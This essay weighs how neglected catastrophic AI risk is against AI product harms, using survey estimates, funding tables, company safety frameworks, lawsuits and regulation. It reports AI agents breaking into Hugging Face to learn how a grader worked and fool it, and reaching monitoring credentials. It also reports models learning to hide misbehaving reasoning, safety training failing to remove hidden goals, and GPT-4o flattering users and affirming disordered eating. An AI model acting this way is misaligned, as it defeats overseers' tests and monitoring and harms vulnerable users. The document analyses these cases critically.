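Both versions also need a probability, and estimates vary widely. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review his report on power-seeking AI. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, the lowest figure would mean 1,600 expected deaths, about as many as $8 million of malaria nets would prevent.

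Most estimates are far higher than that. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Even a 0.38% chance means about 30 million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours collects these figures and adds that powerful AI now looks closer than it did in 2022 and 2023.

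Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such numbers mean much. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no observation today could establish that it won't happen. But astronomers kept watching YR4 while its path was uncertain, and if research could show that the risk from AI is close to zero, that is a reason to fund the research.

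More specifically, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in many minor tasks before any organisation let it make important decisions, so one that took commands too literally would fail early. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that a system's makers can look inside it and use other AI to help catch deception.

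The Hugging Face breach is a partial counterexample. OpenAI's agents had found a way to produce answers to a cybersecurity test without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its agents had broken into another company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

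Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguard depends on people deciding how much access to give a system. These agents took access that nobody had given them, and they did it during testing, when developers should catch such behaviour. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main defences should lie outside the AI company, and in this case the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew it was responsible.

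The breach is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), noted that the agents set no goals of their own and that OpenAI could still shut them down. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody has substantial evidence of AI systems pursuing open-ended long-term goals or seeking power without prompting. The breach mostly supports the claim that a leading company can lose track of what its systems are doing. That makes a serious accident more likely, but extinction also requires systems that keep fighting for control. The breach therefore supports the present-generation version of the argument more strongly than the longtermist one.

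### How neglected frontier risk is

In 2022 Benjamin Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 300 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Hilton put 2020 spending on this work at around $50 million, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours now cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people and thinks a few thousand work on major AI risks. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, says thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone.

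The growth from 300 to 1,100 partly reflects a change of method. The 2025 count adds up estimated staff at just over 100 organisations, with about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other work. The same analyst's figure for 2022 was 400, so the like-for-like increase was a little under threefold. The count leaves out many people at universities and other places that don't call their work AI safety. It also includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms rather than catastrophic risk.

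By any of these estimates, the field is small. The Nature Conservancy, a single American environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

Funding has grown faster than the workforce. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures for the main donors, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
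| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

These totals are rough. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be a large part of all spending.

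More money is now coming from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. Part of that programme concerns AI's effects on young people, which would often count as product harm. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

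The founders' and employees' fortunes could matter much more. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports. Anthropic has since gone public. The projection assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, who together hold about $370 billion, give away 10% a year. That total covers every cause, but if only 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than its main donors expect to give in 2026. The money would also depend on the share prices of the companies whose systems the field examines, so a crash could quickly make the field neglected again.

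### What a tenfold rise does to the argument

Suppose the number of people working on frontier risk has grown tenfold since 2022, from 300 to 3,000. Under the logarithmic rule, one more person now achieves a tenth as much. If one more person working on frontier risk achieved 1,000 times as much as one more working on some product harm in 2022, they would still achieve 100 times as much today, as long as nothing else has changed. If they achieved only five times as much in 2022, they would now achieve half as much. Under the square-root relationship found in young fields, the value of one more person would fall only about threefold.

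In the discussion of the essay on extinction risk, Nanda found it "totally sufficient" that the chance of extinction was 1% and that fewer than 500 people were working on it. The figure of 500 is now out of date. This matters little to longtermists, who think the stakes are so large that a factor of ten hardly changes the case. People who count only the living, and whose estimate barely justified the work, need to redo the calculation. They may also want to raise their estimate of the risk, since doubling it would partly offset the drop in what each additional person can contribute as the field grows.

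The change has probably reduced the value of an additional dollar more than that of an additional capable researcher. Expected giving in 2026 is about 37 times Hilton's estimate of the field's spending in 2020, while the workforce has probably grown about tenfold since 2022, though the years and definitions don't match exactly.

### Whether more work helps

Ben Millwood, replying to Nanda, objected that an important problem isn't enough, and that a person also needs good reason to think a particular plan will lower the risk. Millwood pointed out that people in the field disagree about whether most alignment research does this, and that many think careless work could make things worse. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to get more priority, but most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Some people believe that nothing short of stopping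 AI development will work.

Some results do seem clearly useful, however. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers found that when they trained a model not to think about misbehaving, it could learn to hide those thoughts and misbehave anyway. A company that didn't know this might have ruined one of its best warning systems while trying to make its model safer. This is good evidence that some safety research has helped, though it doesn't show how much the three-thousandth researcher will add.

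Premise 3 doesn't depend on alignment research alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences around AI, for example by screening purchases of materials for bioweapons and protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in this kind of resilience. If they are right about that reluctance, some of the most neglected work on frontier risk may be work that its best-known sceptics support.

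### Why the market might miss it

A company has more reason to avoid hurting its customers, who can leave, than to avoid hurting other people. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers face heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are "unlikely to bear the social cost" of the harms they cause. After a catastrophe, they couldn't pay the full damages even if a court ordered them to. If a pandemic killed 50 million people, and each death were valued at only $1 million, the damages would be $50 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care whether the disaster kills one million people or fifty million.

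Less severe AI harms can also fall on outsiders. The victim of a sexual deepfake, for example, is usually not a customer of the company that made the image generator. But the worst catastrophes, such as human extinction, are unusual because nobody would be left to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor list many American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost, but people first had time to see the accidents, work out the causes and write the rules.

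This point is weaker if smaller failures come first. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, but afterwards OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and was doing more to isolate the models it tests. A series of such warnings could make AI much safer if they resemble the eventual danger and companies respond to them before their systems become much more capable.

Many people expect commercial incentives to fix misalignment anyway. Nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that tried to overpower its owner, so a company that wants to sell robots has to make them obedient. This argument has some merit. Companies train models on human feedback partly because it makes their products more useful, and the same training makes the models less likely to do harm.

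80,000 Hours replies that customers can punish only the faults they notice. An advanced system with dangerous aims might behave perfectly until it had enough power to pursue them, and it would sell very well until then. In 2024 Anthropic researchers gave models simple malicious goals and then put them through standard safety training. The models appeared harmless afterward but still had the goals. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden goal, but not that ordinary training would produce one. If ordinary training never does, the market may work well enough.

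80,000 Hours also argues that companies can't reliably control their models even when they have strong financial reasons to. Its examples include an OpenAI update that flattered users absurdly, an xAI model that called itself "MechaHitler", and allegations that chatbots have encouraged suicide. These are good examples, but they pose a problem for premise 4 because they are product harms. If the profit motive failed to prevent faults that any user could see, a donor can't assume it will prevent other product harms.

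## Whether company teams and market pressure take care of product harms

Premise 4 is that product harms already have people, laws and commercial incentives working against them. The people are mostly AI company employees. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish policies on catastrophic risk, and each covers most ordinary product harms under separate rules.

### How companies divide the work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, applies to catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says other risks matter too, but leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The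 scaling policy therefore applies when someone with a science degree asks Anthropic's model for help making nerve gas, while the Usage Policy covers requests for help writing threatening messages to a former partner.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise applies only to severe risks, and Google relies on its other safety practices for the rest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google, covers only harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole, because developers can't wait to see such harm before deciding how to prevent it. It leaves out mistakes, in which an AI system does harm without knowing it, since ordinary testing should make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. It also leaves out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems and often call for new norms or institutions.

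This reasoning implies that developers can wait for smaller harms to appear and then fix them. Most software improves this way, but somebody gets hurt first, and the company has to notice the harm. The American hospital score would count as one of these smaller harms, and it was in wide use before anyone showed that it was biased.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, having decided that it did not meet the criteria for a tracked risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires such a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

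Many product harms could never meet this standard. A chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides would not be severe enough to qualify. One that slowly made millions of people lonelier might fail the last test, because the harm would be gradual and perhaps reversible. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

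In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that could stop it from launching a model. Fortune (2025) reported that under the old framework, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, and persuasion was one of the risks it graded. Since the change, high persuasiveness alone has not triggered any safeguards under the framework. OpenAI still bans people from using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models persuade users and form relationships with them.

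Experts disagreed about the new version, and some praised its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response but thought OpenAI should still track it. The old framework's highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. That sounds closer to a catastrophe than to a product fault, so thezvi's objection seems right, at least for the extreme case.

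Google went the other way five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, meaning the misuse of a very persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The 2026 version keeps the category. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, but in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to show how the company meets new Californian and European rules. This document sets graded danger levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which a single incident that kills more than 50 people would meet. Even this would probably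 not cover the 500 suicides, since each would be a separate incident.

OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

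### What a trust-and-safety team does

Trust-and-safety teams handle most product harms that fall outside these frameworks. They start with rules, such as a ban on sexual images of real people. Engineers then build classifiers, models that score how likely each message or picture is to break a rule. The system blocks the clearest cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, who can warn a user or close an account. Reviewers pass the most serious cases to senior staff, lawyers or the police.

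OpenAI describes a similar process for safety incidents. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff judge how serious it is, alert the right teams, look for the root cause and contain the damage. They may hold a review afterwards to prevent a repeat.

All this works best when a single message or image shows that something is wrong. A reviewer can recognise a fake nude, but could not have found the bias in the hospital score by looking at one patient, because each score looked normal and nobody had broken a rule. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer's team compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The score's maker then confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new version, which reduced the bias by 84%. The maker seems to have been willing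 to fix the problem once somebody found it.

Moderation and research are different jobs. Moderators decide whether a conversation breaks a rule and what to do about it. A company can employ hundreds of moderators and still lack the research to know how often its chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress, why it does so, and whether a different answer would leave them better off.

Published research suggests that companies give product harms little attention. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight high-risk topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasive or addictive behaviour.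 After an adjustment for shared authorship, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers matched, or about 4%. None covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, and only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering. But only about 240 of the companies' papers concern safety at all, so these topics could make up as much as a quarter of their safety research. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial incentives are probably not the only cause. The study also measures only published work, and trust-and-safety staff rarely publish. Its keywords seem to have missed at least one relevant project, a study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025.

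Companies rarely disclose how many people work on trust and safety, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much unpublished work they do. Hilton estimated how many people work on frontier risk, but without a similar figure for product harm, nobody can say with confidence how much less neglected product harm is.

Companies can also cut this work quickly. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 and helped product designers anticipate harm. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its products at the time. It kept a separate office that wrote its company-wide rules on responsible AI, but lost the people who applied those rules to particular designs.

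### When customers push back

Market pressure works when customers notice a harm, connect it to the product and care enough to complain or leave. All three happened within days of April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter people absurdly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT responded with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

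Users posted so many examples of the fault that it quickly embarrassed OpenAI. VentureBeat (2025) reported that former executives and AI experts had joined the criticism, and that the model had supported outright delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and few regulators could have acted that fast. By the next day it had restored the old version for free users and, according to The Decoder (2025), was about to do the same for paying users.

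But customers had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, which said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

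So people rewarded flattery in individual replies and objected only when it became ridiculous. If the update had been slightly less extreme, it might have lasted for months and done more harm in total. OpenAI did learn something from the episode, and said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. That would give at least some product harms the kind of rule that no longer covers persuasion.

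Markets are much less reliable when customers like the thing that harms them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some preferred its style or had built their work around it, but others had become attached to it. A person who depends on a chatbot for companionship opens it more often and is less likely to cancel, so they may look just like a satisfied customer in the company's usage data.

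Customers have trouble noticing slow harm, even when they would object to it. Someone who becomes more isolated over a year of nightly conversations can't easily tell whether the chatbot contributed, and neither can their family. The flattering update was easy to blame because millions of people saw the same change in the same week.

Victims of sexual deepfakes are rarely customers, so they usually can't pressure a company by refusing to buy its product, and the features that hurt them may attract paying customers. Job applicants don't choose the software that rejects them either, and the employers who buy it might be happy with a tool that saves time. News coverage can still shame a company into acting on behalf of people who aren't its customers, but only after somebody has uncovered the harm.

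Competition can even push companies to relax their safety rules. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta began to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families sued Character.AI, a smaller rival, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also note that OpenAI dropped restrictions on depicting real people in its image generator. Neither decision proves that the companies ignored the risks, since they may have relied on other safeguards. But they probably would not have relaxed their rules if they had expected customers to punish them for this sort of harm.

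### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder turned the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of roughly 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
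| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million (if the overlap is complete) and almost 3 million (if there is none).

OpenAI calls the estimates rough, and at rates this low a small error can greatly distort them. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would add about 800,000 people, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. It might also miss people who hide their distress or describe it indirectly. The weekly figures can't be added up to give a yearly one. The yearly number of people who talked about suicide could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

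Above all, the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In a typical year around 5% of American adults say they have seriously thought about suicide, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because it was free and available at three in the morning, and some may have felt better afterwards. To find out whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people, researchers would have to compare similar people over time who used different versions of it, or none. The estimate for emotional dependence is somewhat more worrying, because people can't depend on ChatGPT without using it, though some of them would have been just as lonely without it.

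OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it also said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. This is a real achievement if it holds up in ordinary use, but a relative figure doesn't show how many people still get poor replies. Suppose that a tenth of the 1.2 million people who talked about suicide or self-harm had been getting a poor reply each week. That would be 120,000 people, and the improvement would leave between 24,000 and 42,000.

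The company also added emotional reliance and mental health to the tests it runs on new models. In an addendum to its report on GPT-5, OpenAI said it had built these tests around conversations its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but outsiders can't use them to work out how many people are still getting dangerous replies.

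Supporters of premise 4 can reasonably cite this as evidence. OpenAI brought in 170 experts and changed a product that 800 million people use, which no charity could have done. It has continued the work, and its *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers from October 2026. But the estimates came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch and two months after parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. It is difficult to know how much market pressure contributed.

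The case also shows why outsiders can't easily take over when a company does too little. Only OpenAI has the conversations, and Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have good legal and commercial reasons to keep such records private. In terms of the three factors, research on chatbots and mental health may be quite neglected but still a poor use of a donor's money, because independent researchers can't get the data. Funding lawyers or campaigners to open up access might do more good than funding another researcher.

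### Catastrophic-risk work loses out too

Companies may not spend generously on frontier risk either. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total by 2026. Even so, people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

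A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and had divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now handle the risks by subject, and nobody appears to have lost their job. It is unclear whether anyone below Jain still assesses the risks together, which could matter for incidents like the Hugging Face attack that involve both hacking skill and a loss of control.

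These episodes weaken the idea that product harms have a well-staffed team and catastrophic risks have nobody. Leike complained that safety research had lost out to new products, and Microsoft's ethics and society team could have made the same complaint a year earlier. For a donor, whether product harms are less neglected than catastrophic risks depends on the harm. Fake nudes and absurd flattery are easy to see, and companies have strong reasons to act on them. Emotional dependence and hidden discrimination may get as little attention relative to their size as some catastrophic risks do.

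Embarrassment also seems to get companies to act on frontier risk. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin. The Superalignment team had asked for computing power before anything had gone wrong, and mostly didn't get it.

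## Whether courts and regulators take care of product harms

When customers can't or won't push back against a harm, the law is the main remaining pressure on the company. Several kinds of law already apply to AI products, and most of them are much older than chatbots.

### What each kind of law requires

| Kind of law | What someone has to prove | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A product had a defective design or poor warnings, and the defect caused an injury | After an injury |
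| Negligence | The company owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused an injury | After an injury |
| Consumer protection | The company misled or unfairly treated its customers | Once the product is on sale, with or without an injury |
| Data protection | The company handled personal data without a valid legal basis or proper safeguards | Before or after an injury |
| Anti-discrimination | A decision treated people worse because of race, age or a similar trait, or screened out a group without good reason | Usually after people have lost a job, a loan or care |
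| Chatbot statutes | The company lacks a safeguard that the statute requires | Before or after an injury |

Product liability appeals to injured people because they usually don't have to prove that the company was careless. But it covers products, not services, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Both product liability and negligence also require proof of causation, which is difficult after a suicide. The person may have been ill before using the app, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act.

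Courts can sometimes step in before a harm gets worse. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could seek the order only because the harassment had already started and she knew ChatGPT was involved.

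Data-protection regulators can act without proving that a product has injured anyone. In February 2023, for example, Italy's regulator ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no working age check. It fined the company €5 million two years later.

Discrimination is harder to prove, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used it. A judge did not let other applicants over 40 join the age-discrimination claim until May 2025. A month earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about tools that screen out a group unintentionally. The hospital score that underrated Black patients' needs caused the same kind of unintentional harm. Such cases now depend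 mostly on states and private lawyers.

### The suits over chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted his death, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

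The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. She also allowed product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, reads the ruling as holding that the chatbot is a product and that its output is not protected speech, but the second point overstates what the judge wrote.

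No appeals court reviewed these points, because Character.AI, its founders and Google settled in January 2026. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies avoided a trial, so other families have no verdict to rely on.

Character.AI changed its product before it settled. It added a pop-up with a suicide hotline around the time Garcia sued. It made a much bigger change in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. By then the company also faced other suits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, so it is hard to say how much Garcia's suit contributed to the bigger change.

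Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to block users in conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. It introduced parental controls within five weeks. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times.

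The Raines' case is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco. It began with 13 suits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and had grown to 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability. In 2023 a California judge accepted a similar argument from social media companies but still let negligence claims against them proceed. If the same happens here, the families can continue, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Swift (2026) reported in July that the litigation could last years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

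One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and went along with Mathias's wish to schedule social media posts for after he died. "We were not worried," his father said of ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, the case shows that parental controls do little when parents see no reason to turn them on.

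Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. To win on the safety claims, a state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But a company that said nothing about safety would be harder to sue for misleading people, because consumer-protection law works best against companies that have made promises.

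These suits also cover frontier risk. The states cite the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. Courts may therefore judge OpenAI's conduct on catastrophic risk under an old law against misleading customers.

### Grok's sexualised images

The Grok case should have been easier for regulators, since sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere and these were public. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by scaling up from about 100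 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, so it is not a minimum, but even a tenth as many would be a terrible failure.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks. X limited image generation on its site to paying customers, then said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. In January Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

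Nine months later, Ofcom had only just begun to decide whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. But Ofcom's investigation did find that some users could reach pornography on X without proving their age, and X then changed its systems to block them.

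The European Union's Digital Services Act, already in force, was meant to prevent this. It requires very large platforms to look for risks in their services and reduce them in advance. X had filed three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The European Commission began investigating in January 2026 and had not finished by early December.

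An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it hasn't enforced the old ones. The Commission's slowness supports that doubt, though banning the tools could at least avoid arguments over which services a risk report has to cover. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. This limits how far an image spreads, but only after the victim has found it.

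### Laws written for AI

In autumn 2025, California's governor signed two AI laws within two weeks of each other, one mostly about product harm and one about frontier risk. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companion chatbots | Developers of the largest AI models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Keep and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
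| Reports to the state | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Who can sue under it | Anyone injured by a violation | Only the state's attorney general |
| Payment per violation | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Up to $1 million |

SB 243 also requires companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from showing known minors sexual images. The law is an improvement on waiting for a wrongful-death suit, because a company that has no protocol violates it even if no one has died. Its weakness is that a company can have a protocol that works badly. Most of the extra protections also apply only to users the company knows are minors, so they would not have covered Zane Shamblin, who was 23 and whose family's suit against OpenAI is the subject of McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

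SB 53 likewise leaves most of the substance to the company. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require outsiders to test a model before release. The catastrophes it covers are single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company also has to report some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face breach is the best-known example of the danger the law addresses, but it injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it had to be reported.

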